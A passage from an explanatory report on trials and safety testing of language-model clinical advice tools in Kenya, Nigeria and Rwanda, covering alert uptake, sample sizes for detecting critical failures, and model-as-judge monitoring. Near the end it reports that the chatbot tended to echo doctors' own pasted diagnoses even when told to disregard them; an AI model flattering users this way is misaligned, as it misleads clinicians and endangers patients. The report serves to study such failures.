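| Clinic A | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 3,000 | 96 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 70 (1.8%) | 4,000 | 104 (2.6%) |

The tool cuts treatment failures by a fifth in each clinic. When the clinics' results are combined, it appears to raise failures by half, because most patients in the tool group were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this error.

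Some clinics in the real trial were just as unbalanced, because the researchers randomized officers rather than patients. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the 675 patients saw an officer without the tool, while at Kawangware 329 of 353 saw one who had it. If failures were more common at clinics like Kawangware, the raw comparison made the tool look worse than it was, and the adjusted figure is better. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because some clinics had almost no patients in one group and this kind of statistical model pulls their estimates towards the overall average.

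The estimate of 0.77 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.55 (45% fewer failures) to 1.08 (8% more). In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which is just outside the 95% interval. A smaller benefit remains quite possible, as does no benefit.

Even a small benefit would matter, because Penda has about 400,000 visits a year and 5 fewer failures per 1,000 visits would mean 2,000 fewer a year. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 15 times as many as the trial analysed.

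The comparison group may also have been unusually good. All of Penda's clinicians had access to the older button in 2024, and about half had just had access to the newer version for up to 11 weeks. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the model's first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed level among the rest, which suggests that clinicians learned from it. Some of them probably then joined the trial's comparison group, where what they had learned would make the measured difference smaller than the tool's full effect.

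The trial provides little evidence about emergencies. It excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral on arrival, and only 33 patients were hospitalised or died during the study. Agweyu and colleagues say that finding no difference does not prove equal safety.

### Alerts that clinicians did not follow

The Kenyan doctors also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts, the model's most serious warnings. They rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

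Most of the unjustified decisions seem to reflect under-reliance on the advice. Only 82 of the alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so even if the officers made an unjustified decision about every one of those, at least 634 unjustified decisions involved sound advice. Unless the reviewers objected to officers following sound advice, the officers must have ignored it or followed only part of it.

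The true figure may be lower for several reasons. The reviewers worked from records, so an officer who acted on an alert but didn't write it down would appear to have ignored it. Some alerts were about the record itself, since Penda had set missing vital signs to trigger a red alert. Clinicians in the earlier study also complained that some alerts were wrong. One said the tool flagged injections even when the note explained that the patient was vomiting everything. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, when changing the plan was awkward.

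Penda had faced the same problem during the rollout. In the first month, by the model's count, clinicians who could see its alerts resolved hardly more of the flagged problems than clinicians who could not. Managers then coached individuals, named a champion in each clinic, and showed clinicians how their records compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% with the tool, compared with 40% without it. Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors found on record review grew from 4% to 13%.

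This method can reduce under-reliance, but it gives a clinician who rightly overrules a bad alert the same mark as one who ignores a good alert. Clinicians who care about their marks therefore have a reason to follow even the 4% of alerts that are unsafe or inappropriate.

### Kano: one patient, two examinations

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) checked the model's advice against the patient as well as the record. The study covered 660 patient visits and 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano from January to May 2025. Its registration, Abaluck's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (2025), lists the model as OpenAI's o1-mini.

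Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and medicines. The model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. The patient then went to a doctor at the same clinic, who started afresh and gave the treatment, so the model's advice never reached the patient. Afterwards the doctor compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Until 25 February, a software error always put the original plan first, so the researchers discarded the doctors' ratings from before that date. They also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with symptoms.

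The health workers acted on the model's advice, changing the tests in 33% of their plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. After 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care, and after only 0.5% they reported an error by the model. The error figure is probably too low, because reporting an error meant extra paperwork. In the exit survey, 10 of 18 respondents agreed that the advice had contained errors.

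The doctors who had examined the patients found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the advice lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points, and useless tests became slightly more common. For about half of the patients, the doctors expected the same amount of harm from the plans before and after the advice. The share of plans with a risk of very severe harm fell by about one point, from 3%, which might be a real benefit in a few dangerous cases or might be chance.

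The laboratory results agree with the doctors. With the model's advice, health workers ordered about 4 fewer malaria tests per 100 patients. This was sensible in the dry season, and nearly all the omitted tests would have been negative. But they also ordered 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infection per 100 patients, and each set of extra tests found only one case. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions stayed about the same.

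In one malaria case, a health worker received correct advice from the model to make sure the malaria test was positive before treating. In response, she removed the test from the plan and kept the drug.

### Why the health workers gained so little

The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient, although its instructions were to give brief advice on the most important points. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify whether each suggestion would bring the plan closer to the doctor's. About 53% would have brought it closer, 35% would have moved it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear.

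Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions. They followed those that pointed towards the doctor's plan only slightly more often (37%) than those that pointed away from it (34%), although they had been told that the advice might be flawed and that they should adopt only what they agreed with. The trained doctors in the Lahore trials also accepted much wrong advice, so it is not surprising that people with less medical training struggled to tell helpful suggestions from unhelpful ones.

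These health workers had less at stake than usual because they knew a doctor would treat the patient. They were also working beyond their normal role, and said they would ordinarily have referred 77% of the patients to a doctor. In an understaffed public clinic, however, a health worker may have to treat such patients herself.

The findings from Nairobi and Kano seem to point to opposite remedies. Penda's reviewers wanted clinicians to follow more of the advice. In Kano, following all of it would have meant two changes per patient towards the doctor's plan and 1.3 away from it. The difference may be partly due to what each team measured. Penda's reviewers judged only whether the advice in the most serious alerts was safe and appropriate, and advice can be both without being what a doctor who has seen the patient would choose. Penda's tool may also have been better, after a year of adjustment,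 at giving advice only when it was needed.

### When reviewers and bedside doctors disagree

Three academic doctors in Kano reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, with two doctors assessing each patient's plans. They had the health worker's two plans, the treating doctor's notes and the test results, but had never met the patient. The table shows the effect of the model's advice, in percentage points, as judged by these reviewers and by the doctors who had examined the same 59 patients.

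| | Academic reviewers | Examining doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans with a risk of short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Lead of the revised plan as the less harmful one | +25.4 | −7.1 |

All four of the academics' figures are too large to attribute to chance, unlike any of the examining doctors' figures. The two groups differ most on which plan would do less harm. Prejudice against AI does not seem to explain the disagreement, because the examining doctors gave better ratings to plans they believed the model had helped with.

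Abaluck and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model tended to add care for it, which the academics thought valuable, even though its instructions were to give high blood pressure low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The sample answer in the paper, about a woman with a painful leg joint, lists her blood pressure first.

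The academics may have been right. They had more training, and untreated high blood pressure can cause strokes years later. The examining doctors may have given too much weight to the patient's immediate complaint. Or they may have known something that was not in the notes, such as that this patient was unlikely to take a daily tablet for a condition she couldn't feel.

The examining doctors are not a perfect standard either. They had ordered the test for only 4 of the 49 patients found to have anaemia, no more than the health workers had in their original plans. A plan can therefore improve while becoming less like the doctor's. The disappointing result in Kano is still fairly convincing because the laboratory tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, also showed no clear gain.

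Reviews of notes have a more general weakness, which also affects the Penda results, because the reviewer sees the patient only through the clinician's writing. If the pregnant woman in the invented case says that her baby has been "sleeping" and the health worker leaves it out, the record describes an ordinary fever. A model can help the health worker write a thorough record, with a full set of vital signs and a careful plan for malaria. A reviewer would then rate the record highly, even though the woman would still go home. The model can prevent this only if it prompts the health worker to ask whether the baby is moving.

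A note can also improve while the care stays the same. At Penda, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 for those without it by the end of the rollout. Errors fell most in history-taking, where it is hardest for a reviewer to tell whether the clinician didn't ask a question or just didn't record the answer. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, and its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the doctors' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also checked the notes during the visit.

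In the randomized trial, too, reviewers found better diagnoses, fuller notes and better treatment plans among officers with the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, and 76% of feverish patients got antibiotics with the tool, compared with 79% without it. These groups were small, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per visit with the tool, which suggests that at least some prescriptions changed.

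Asking patients has its own bias. In the earlier Penda study, patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some patients are evidently satisfied because they got the drug they came for. A tool that stops needless antibiotics could therefore improve care and still lead more patients to look for treatment elsewhere.

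### Which language the model read

The articles on these studies do not give the language of the consultations. Many of Penda's patients probably spoke Swahili or a mix of Swahili and English, and most patients in Kano probably spoke Hausa.

The notes were almost certainly in English. Penda's notes went to a panel of doctors from around the world, with no mention of translation. In Kano, the model's instructions and the sample answer are in English. So both teams tested the most common of the four routes, in which the clinician listens in one language and consults the model in another. Neither team measured what the clinician lost in translating.

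In an experiment in Kano, Abaluck and colleagues took the health workers' plans, replaced their description of the patient with the doctor's, and asked the model again. Its advice on laboratory tests improved. Suggestions that matched the doctor's choices rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that didn't match fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on medicines hardly changed. Poor information from the health workers was therefore only a small part of the problem, unless the doctors' notes also left out important details. The experiment can't show whether the health workers lost details in translation or never asked for them.

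If health workers used a tool in Hausa or Swahili, its advice would have the same weaknesses in filtering and note-taking, plus any mistakes the model makes in the language. But a health worker who can enter the patient's own words may lose less of what the patient said. No trial in a working clinic has yet measured which effect is larger.

The choice of reviewer would matter even more than it did in Kano. If the tool turned a Hausa conversation into an English note, a Hausa-speaking doctor who examined the same patient could detect a mistranslation, but someone reading only the note could not.

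### From a built-in tool to a chatbot on a phone

Penda's tool automatically received the patient's vital signs, notes and test results, along with a summary of Kenyan guidelines. When a health worker uses ChatGPT on her phone, the chatbot has only the patient details she types in and no information about which drugs her clinic stocks. Mistakes like the one about the cough syrup are therefore likely to be more common.

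A chatbot on a phone also gives no advice until someone asks. Njeri would have had no reason to consult one about a baby with a cold, so the alert about his heart is the kind of benefit that informal use can't provide. The old AI Consult button is closer to informal use, but even that was built into the patient record and came with training. The Penda results are therefore not good evidence that a phone chatbot would catch errors clinicians don't suspect.

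Clinicians may also trust advice more when they have asked for it. Penda's officers got warnings they had not requested and often ignored them. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is unsure and wants an answer, so she may be more likely to accept a bad one. The studies did not test this, but because of this possibility, the under-reliance at Penda does not show that automation bias is rare among people who use chatbots informally.

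Health workers elsewhere would probably also struggle to tell a chatbot's good advice from its bad advice. The health workers in Kano had the same training as those who run many Nigerian health posts, and the researchers built the tool partly to imitate how clinicians already consult chatbots. Newer models should give fewer bad suggestions than o1-mini or GPT-4o, so failing to spot them would do less harm, but newer models will not by themselves make health workers better at spotting those that remain.

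### The hotline in Kano and Oyo

A study under way in Nigeria comes closer to the conditions of a rural health post. PATH, a global health charity, runs the trial with Viamo, a company that provides information services by phone. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes the Community Health Extension Worker Assistant (CHEWA), a free phone line that answers clinical questions aloud using a language model. It works on a basic phone without an internet connection. PATH and Viamo planned to start the trial in June 2025 and include 100 extension workers in the states of Kano and Oyo and about 3,000 patients.

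PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) cites a precedent for its hotline, a 2010 study in southern Nigeria in which extension workers achieved good results when they could telephone a doctor. The hotline would replace the doctor with a model that is always available. During the trial, medical experts read the transcript of each call on the same day. If they find unsafe advice, one of them phones the health worker with a correction, and the team tries to reach the patient.

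Those checks should show how often the hotline gives dangerous advice to people who chose to ask for it. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's staff had done a smaller check of this kind on the old button and found no unsafe advice in a random sample of 100 cases, which is too few to rule out rare dangers. The hotline's checks may be less effective at finding speech recognition errors unless the experts also listen to the recordings. It is unclear from the announcement whether health workers can speak Hausa in Kano and Yoruba in Oyo or have to use English. PATH does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

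## How a chatbot should be tested in a language before clinical use

No published study has followed patients from what they tell a chatbot in a smaller language, through the advice it gives, to their health afterwards. Translated exams don't include the way patients talk, and the trials in clinics almost certainly used English notes and were too small to detect rare but serious harms. A health ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe in Hausa therefore needs to run several tests. It should start with the cheap ones that don't expose patients to the advice, so that it can reject a chatbot with an obvious fault before running the expensive ones.

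| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Does the advice affect patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from local speakers, marked by local clinicians | Misread words, unsuitable drugs, missed danger signs | What happens in a real consultation | No |
| Silent trial | Failures with real patients' speech | How health workers respond to the advice | No |
| Trial in which a doctor treats every patient | Bad advice that health workers accept | Effects on patients' health | No |
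| Monitored trial | Effects on care and health | Very rare harm | Yes, with daily checks |

In a silent trial, a model gives advice on real patients and experts judge it, but the people giving care never see it.

### Questions in the words people use

*HealMed* and similar benchmarks start from English exams, so a new set of questions has to come from people who speak the language, and one speaker is not enough. *KinyaMed* (2026), a collection of medical phrases in Kinyarwanda, relies on a single person, who wrote about half of the phrases and approved machine drafts for the rest. No clinician has approved any of them. The project has designed a better check but has not yet run it. A second speaker would rate each phrase to catch errors, and would independently write new versions to catch phrases that are correct but that other people would not use. The independent versions matter for safety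 because women in another district may use a quite different expression for a baby that has stopped moving.

Collecting questions from many people is feasible. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), field workers recruited 9,035 people across all seven provinces of Nepal, at places such as schools and mothers' groups. About a fifth were community health volunteers. Participants asked a chatbot their own questions in return for a little phone credit. This method produces far more varied questions than one author could write, although someone who has just attended a workshop may ask different questions from someone with a frightening symptom.

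In the Rwandan question study, Rutunda and colleagues used only complete, structured questions. This made for a fair comparison with doctors, but a safety test should also include some incomplete questions, because a chatbot in use will receive them. If a message doesn't mention that the patient is pregnant, the best reply may be to ask whether she is. The test should therefore allow several turns, and markers should give credit for a good follow-up question.

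The test also has to match how health workers use the chatbot. If they mostly type in English, the researchers should play them a patient's words in Hausa and let them write the English message themselves. Otherwise the test would skip the translation step, where the mention of the "sleeping" baby is lost.

### Local markers and a list of dangerous errors

Local clinicians notice mistakes that others miss. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 1,469 records from the old AI Consult button at Penda's clinics in Kenya. In one answer, the model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it treated an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

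The same review shows why an average is not enough. The reviewers found that 99% of the answers agreed with local guidelines, but 7.8% contained a potentially harmful recommendation and 2.5% raised a major safety concern. An answer can follow the guideline in general and still include one dangerous drug. Of the 115 answers with potentially harmful recommendations, 67 at least partly influenced the clinician's final notes, though follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. In 118 visits, the advice removed a risk from the clinician's own plan, so a fair test also has to count the risks a chatbot removes.

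Markers should agree on a list of critical failures before they see any answers, as the dentists in the Georgian study did. For maternal care, the list might include failing to send a woman with a danger sign to hospital, recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, and reversing an instruction in translation. Two clinicians should mark each answer independently, and a third should settle disputes. If they still can't agree whether an answer is dangerous, it should count as a failure. The Rwandan study instead removed such questions, including 3 of the 108 in Kinyarwanda.

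### How many clean answers are enough

If a chatbot's true rate of critical failure is *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When a test finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

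The next table shows what this means if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asks one question per working day. At 240 working days a year, that is 14.4 million questions.

| Answers with no critical failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 2.9% | 411,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 144,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 43,200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 14,400 |
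| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,440 |

The first row uses 105 answers, the number of Kinyarwanda questions in the Rwandan study. Finding no dangerous answers among them would be encouraging, but it could not distinguish a very safe chatbot from one that endangers hundreds of thousands of patients a year.

Penda's experience shows that a small check can be too reassuring. Its staff found no unsafe advice in 100 cases from the old button, but that result is compatible with any rate up to 3%. If 2.5% of answers raised major concerns, as in the larger review, a sample of 100 would contain none about 8% of the time. Under the reviewers' broader definition of harm, which covered 7.8% of answers, finding none would have been almost impossible. Either the staff were lucky or, more likely, they counted fewer kinds of answers as unsafe.

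A rule that allows no failures can also reject a good chatbot. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 answers is 78%. With one failure, the upper bound is about 4.7/*n*, so keeping it below 0.1% would take about 4,700 answers. With two failures, the bound is about 6.3/*n*, and the test would need about 6,300 answers. The ministry should choose the size of the test and the number of failures it will tolerate in advance. Otherwise, a developer could keep adding questions until the result looked acceptable.

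The formula holds only if the answers are independent, the questions resemble real use and markers catch every failure. Asking 300 questions ten times each does not give 3,000 independent answers, because a chatbot that misunderstands a phrase will probably do so all ten times. If markers notice only 60% of critical failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

Random questions are also inefficient for finding missed emergencies. Suppose 2% of questions concern an emergency. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about 60 emergencies, and even if the chatbot handled them all correctly, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 5% of emergencies. It would be better to test 300 emergencies separately. If the chatbot handled all of those correctly, the upper bound would be 1% of emergencies, or 0.02% of all questions. A random sample would need 15,000 questions to show the same. The ministry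 would still need ordinary questions to find other failures, such as wrong doses.

### Each language and each new version

A good test result applies only to the language and model version tested, so 3,000 good answers in Swahili would not reliably show how well the chatbot answers in Wolof. *Beyond accuracy*, an October 2026 study of advice for women who have recently given birth, recommends recording which model version is in use and validating the model continuously, because updates can change its behaviour.

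At the Rwandan raters' fee of $9.17 per assessment, marking 3,000 answers once costs about $27,500. A country that tests four new chatbot versions a year in five main languages would need to have 60,000 answers marked. This would cost about $550,000, or twice that if two clinicians mark each answer. A donor or a technology company could afford this, but it is a lot for a health ministry to spend on a product it does not control.

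Testers can reuse the questions and the list of critical failures for a new version of the chatbot, provided that both stay unpublished so that developers can't train on them. They could test the emergencies first in every new version, since a failure there would make the rest of the test unnecessary. But the old version's clean answers cannot count towards the new version's 3,000 unless there is good reason to think that the change did not affect medical advice. Users of a free chatbot may not know that the version has changed.

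### Hussein's safety gates for voice systems

A spoken consultation can go wrong at more points than a typed one. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* found that clinically significant errors were common when the app translated real clinic conversations, although the sample was small. In *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, a pediatric heart specialist suggested that five physicians who speak the language check the translations. The study also quotes a request to test voice systems on women, children and old people, because earlier dictation software had mostly been tested on men.

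In *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, Hussein (2026) proposes a way to test the whole chain across six domains. The table applies these domains to the invented case of the pregnant woman with a fever, using examples that are not Hussein's.

| Domain | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Recognising speech that matters clinically | The software leaves out the remark about the baby |
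| Preserving the intended meaning | "Sleeping" becomes a healthy nap |
| Fit with local care | The advice depends on a scan that the health post can't do |
| Recognising risk and reaching a person who can help | The system gives an emergency number that nobody answers |
| Understanding by ear and being able to act | The woman remembers the tablets but not the hospital |
| Governance of the whole system | Nobody can find out which version gave the advice |

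Before testing, the team would define the intended use, the critical failures and the evidence needed in each domain. Clinicians would decide whether a critical failure had occurred. The system would have to meet a minimum safety standard in every domain, and good results in one could not make up for failing another. For example, a system that scored 98% in five domains and 70% in recognising risk would average 93%, but it would fail because it missed three in ten danger signs.

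Hussein illustrates this with a hypothetical Somali-speaking patient in follow-up care after surgery. The system performs well on average but misses a warning sign, and this failure alone could prevent its deployment. Hussein calls the framework an untested conceptual proposal. Nobody has yet shown that teams can apply it or that doing so would make patients safer.

Requiring a system to pass a separate gate in each domain is sound, because good grammar does not help a patient whose complication the system missed. But the proposal deliberately sets no universal thresholds, so each team would have to choose its own and decide how many cases it needs to apply them. A test with many gates can also reject good systems by chance. If a safe system had a 90% chance of passing each of six gates independently, it would pass all six only 53% of the time. This is a reason to test more cases per gate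 rather than let a strong result in one domain offset a failure in another.

### The silent trial in Rwanda

Even good written or recorded questions leave out the back-and-forth of a consultation. Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, describe a silent trial that would capture it. They planned to randomly choose 50 community health workers in each of two Rwandan districts and record 800 ordinary consultations. Health workers in one district already used an app with the national decision rules, while those in the other used paper.

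Software would transcribe each recording and translate it from Kinyarwanda into English. GPT-4 would then receive the conversation, without the health worker's decision, and generate a referral decision, five possible diagnoses and a plan. For the main outcome, panels of three general practitioners would judge whether the health worker's and the model's referral decisions were appropriate, based only on what came up in the consultation. The panels would judge the decisions again after learning how the patient was 5 or 14 days later.

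Referral is a sensible outcome to measure because it is often the most important decision a community health worker makes. The design also lets the model receive a patient's own remarks, including ones a health worker would not have thought worth typing. But the trial would leave four important gaps.

- It excluded emergencies, so it cannot show whether the model would recognise one.
- Its size came from a calculation about average accuracy, which can hide missed referrals. If 100 of the 800 patients needed referral, a model that referred nobody would be right 87.5% of the time. The researchers had assumed 73.3% for the health workers. They did plan to report missed and needless referrals separately, and those figures will be more useful than the overall accuracy.
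- Kinyarwanda-speaking researchers would check a fifth of the transcripts, with an error limit of 15%. If this refers to words, it is too loose for safety, because a transcript can stay within the limit and still lose a vital "not".
- The model would read English. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) announced that the trial would show how popular models perform when prompted in languages like Kinyarwanda, but the protocol tests machine translation followed by English advice. If the doctors judged the English version too, a mistranslation could mislead them and the model in the same way.

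PATH, which leads the trial, promised results for September 2025, and the protocol gave December 2025 as the latest expected date. In July 2026, PATH's programme page, *Large language models for health equity*, listed the protocol and the announcement but no results, and none appear to have come out by early December 2026. The delay is not evidence that the model did badly. Others can copy the trial's design, but the trial has so far provided no evidence that the model is safe.

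### From silent to supervised use

The design that Abaluck and colleagues used in Kano can show whether health workers would recognise bad advice from a chatbot, which a silent trial can't. A doctor treats every patient afterwards, so patients don't have to depend on health workers catching the errors. In Kano, health workers filtered the advice poorly, a weakness that testing the model alone would not have exposed. The design needs a doctor on site, so it is hard to use in the remote health posts where the chatbot would matter most.

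The advice should influence treatment only after these tests, and at first only in a few clinics. The same-day expert review in the Nigerian hotline trial is a good model for supervision, as long as the experts can also listen to the recordings.

Measuring patient outcomes alone would not reveal rare harm. Suppose that a serious harm normally affects 1 patient in 1,000, and that a chatbot doubles that rate. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, about five times as many as Agweyu and colleagues had in their randomized trial in Nairobi. The trial therefore needs people who read the chatbot's advice, and the earlier tests have to count critical failures.

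The team should also decide in advance when to stop. A chatbot that misreads a phrase once is likely to misread it again, so a single critical failure due to language should be enough to pause that use until someone has tested the phrase and its variants.

### What continuous checking costs

Rutunda and colleagues estimated the cost of continuing to check a chatbot's answers after a national launch. Having clinicians assess one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost about $132 million a year at the price the study paid, and over $13 million at a tenth of that price, or about $0.92 per answer. These estimates are for single questions, and longer conversations would take more time to read.

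The table compares this with cheaper methods, again for 14.4 million questions a year. The last row uses invented rates, explained below.

| Method | Approximate yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Clinicians read every answer at the full price | $132 million |
| Clinicians read every answer at a tenth of the price | $13.2 million |
| Clinicians read 3,000 random answers a month at the full price | $330,000 |
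| A model judges every answer | $1.8 million |
| A model judges every answer, and clinicians read those it flags at the full price | $4.5 million |

Random sampling is an efficient way to measure the failure rate because its precision depends on how many answers are read, not how many the chatbot gives. Reading 3,000 answers without finding a failure supports the same upper bound of 0.1% in a district as in a whole country. The ministry could learn from sampling that the chatbot had become dangerous, but because clinicians would read only one answer in 400, they would almost never catch a dangerous answer in time to help the patient who received it.

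Using a model as judge makes it possible to check every answer. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models mark the answers that the Rwandan doctors had already marked. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most expensive, at about $0.12 per answer in Kinyarwanda, and the closest to the doctors, but its average scores matched theirs on only 4 of the 11 measures. GPT-5 marked much more harshly than the doctors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. In Kinyarwanda, three of the five models' scores were clearly further from the doctors' scores, while one model's were closer. Combining several models reduced the effect of language, but the combined scores matched the doctors' on at most 5 measures.

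These comparisons use average scores, so a judge could match the doctors' average and still miss an answer that would kill someone. The doctors are also an imperfect standard, since they often disagreed with one another. For safety monitoring, it would be more useful to know what share of critical failures a judge catches in Kinyarwanda. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors.

Suppose 0.1% of answers are critical failures, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 2% of the sound answers. Out of 1.2 million answers a month, it would flag about 25,000, of which 960 would be real failures. Clinicians would read about 26 flagged answers for each real failure they found, and 240 failures a month would get through. They should therefore also read a random sample of the answers the judge passed, or nobody would notice if it missed more failures than expected.

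Model judges may be better suited to retesting new versions of a chatbot. Williams and colleagues contrast their result with HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria examined. HealthBench's doctors had written specific yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, whereas the Rwandan study asked for general scores from 1 to 5. Local clinicians could write specific criteria, such as "tells the health worker to send the woman to hospital today", for a fixed set of test questions, but not for new questions that come up in live use.

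### The cost of waiting

This testing takes time, and patients may have very little care while they wait. The reviewers of Penda's records had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' initial notes, and considered the risk severe or life-threatening in 9%. A ministry that rejects a chatbot for one critical failure in 1,000 answers could leave patients with much worse care.

The standard should therefore depend on how well health workers do without the chatbot, which the same test questions can measure. If local health workers miss 30% of emergencies, a chatbot that handles 100 emergencies without a failure would be clearly better at recognising them, because it very probably misses fewer than 3%. That would justify moving to the next test before the chatbot has given 3,000 answers without a failure. The larger number matters before a national launch, when even a rare fault would affect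 thousands of people.

The first test need not take long. Ten clinicians who each mark 30 answers a day can mark 3,000 in ten working days. Trials take longer, and the model being tested may be outdated before they finish. The Rwandan team planned to test GPT-4, for example, and companies have since released several generations of better models. Publishing the first test's results straight away would help health workers who already use a chatbot informally, since delaying official approval does not stop them. A monitored trial could then start in the places with the least care, so that people there benefit during the testing.

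A chatbot will not necessarily help where care is scarce. In *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, Vincent (2026) argues that staff in clinics under pressure come to accept risky workarounds as normal, and that new technology introduced there often fails or does further harm. Vincent recommends repairing the worst clinics first and, in others with clear threats to safety, introducing supporting measures along with the new tool. The article is an argument, not a trial, but the problem it describes is real. Patients without transport cannot follow advice to go to hospital today, and researchers should provide for this before a trial starts.

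Other digital tools can help patients while a chatbot is still being tested. *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases* reports that a digital screening tool, which guides Rwandan health workers based on the patient's symptoms, improved care in the community and reduced the burden on health facilities. Patients still need close follow-up, according to the study, so that health workers notice early if they get worse. But testers can check all of a tool with fixed questions in each language before anyone uses it, which they cannot do with a chatbot.

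## Safeguards and rules for clinical use

Testing a chatbot in Hausa takes time, and health workers will keep asking it about their patients in the meantime. A health worker can partly protect her patients by changing how she uses the chatbot. Other protections depend on her employer, the company that makes the chatbot, or the law.

### Whose opinion comes first

The simplest habit is for clinicians to write down their own judgement before reading the chatbot's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order against the reverse with 70 American doctors, who had an hour for up to six written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group, chosen at random, read the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote their own answers first, pasted them into the chatbot with the case,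 and could then revise them.

Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

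This is a weak reason for a health post to ask the chatbot first. The AI alone averaged 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors who relied on it were usually getting good advice. If reading the AI's answer first makes doctors follow it more closely, the danger of doing so when the advice is bad could be hidden in a study where the advice is mostly good. A trial that included wrong advice, like the one in Lahore, would be more relevant to a language in which the chatbot makes more mistakes.

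Some doctors did worse after seeing the AI's advice, even though most of it was sound. Among doctors who answered before seeing the advice, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The researchers could count the 12 declines only because the doctors had written down their first answers. This is a good reason for clinics to have doctors record their own answers before consulting the AI, whether or not that order gives better scores.

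However, the health worker should keep her judgement out of the message. When doctors pasted in their own answers, the AI tended to repeat them, at times even when told to disregard them. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had answered first and 3% of those where the AI had. A health worker who types "I think it's malaria, do you agree?" may get her own opinion back.

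Writing a plan before consulting the chatbot is not enough by itself. The health workers in Kano did this and still filtered the model's advice poorly, since being free to reject suggestions is little help to someone who can't tell which are right. A better rule for emergencies may be that a health worker can use a chatbot's advice as a reason to send a patient to hospital, but never as a reason to drop a referral she had already decided on.

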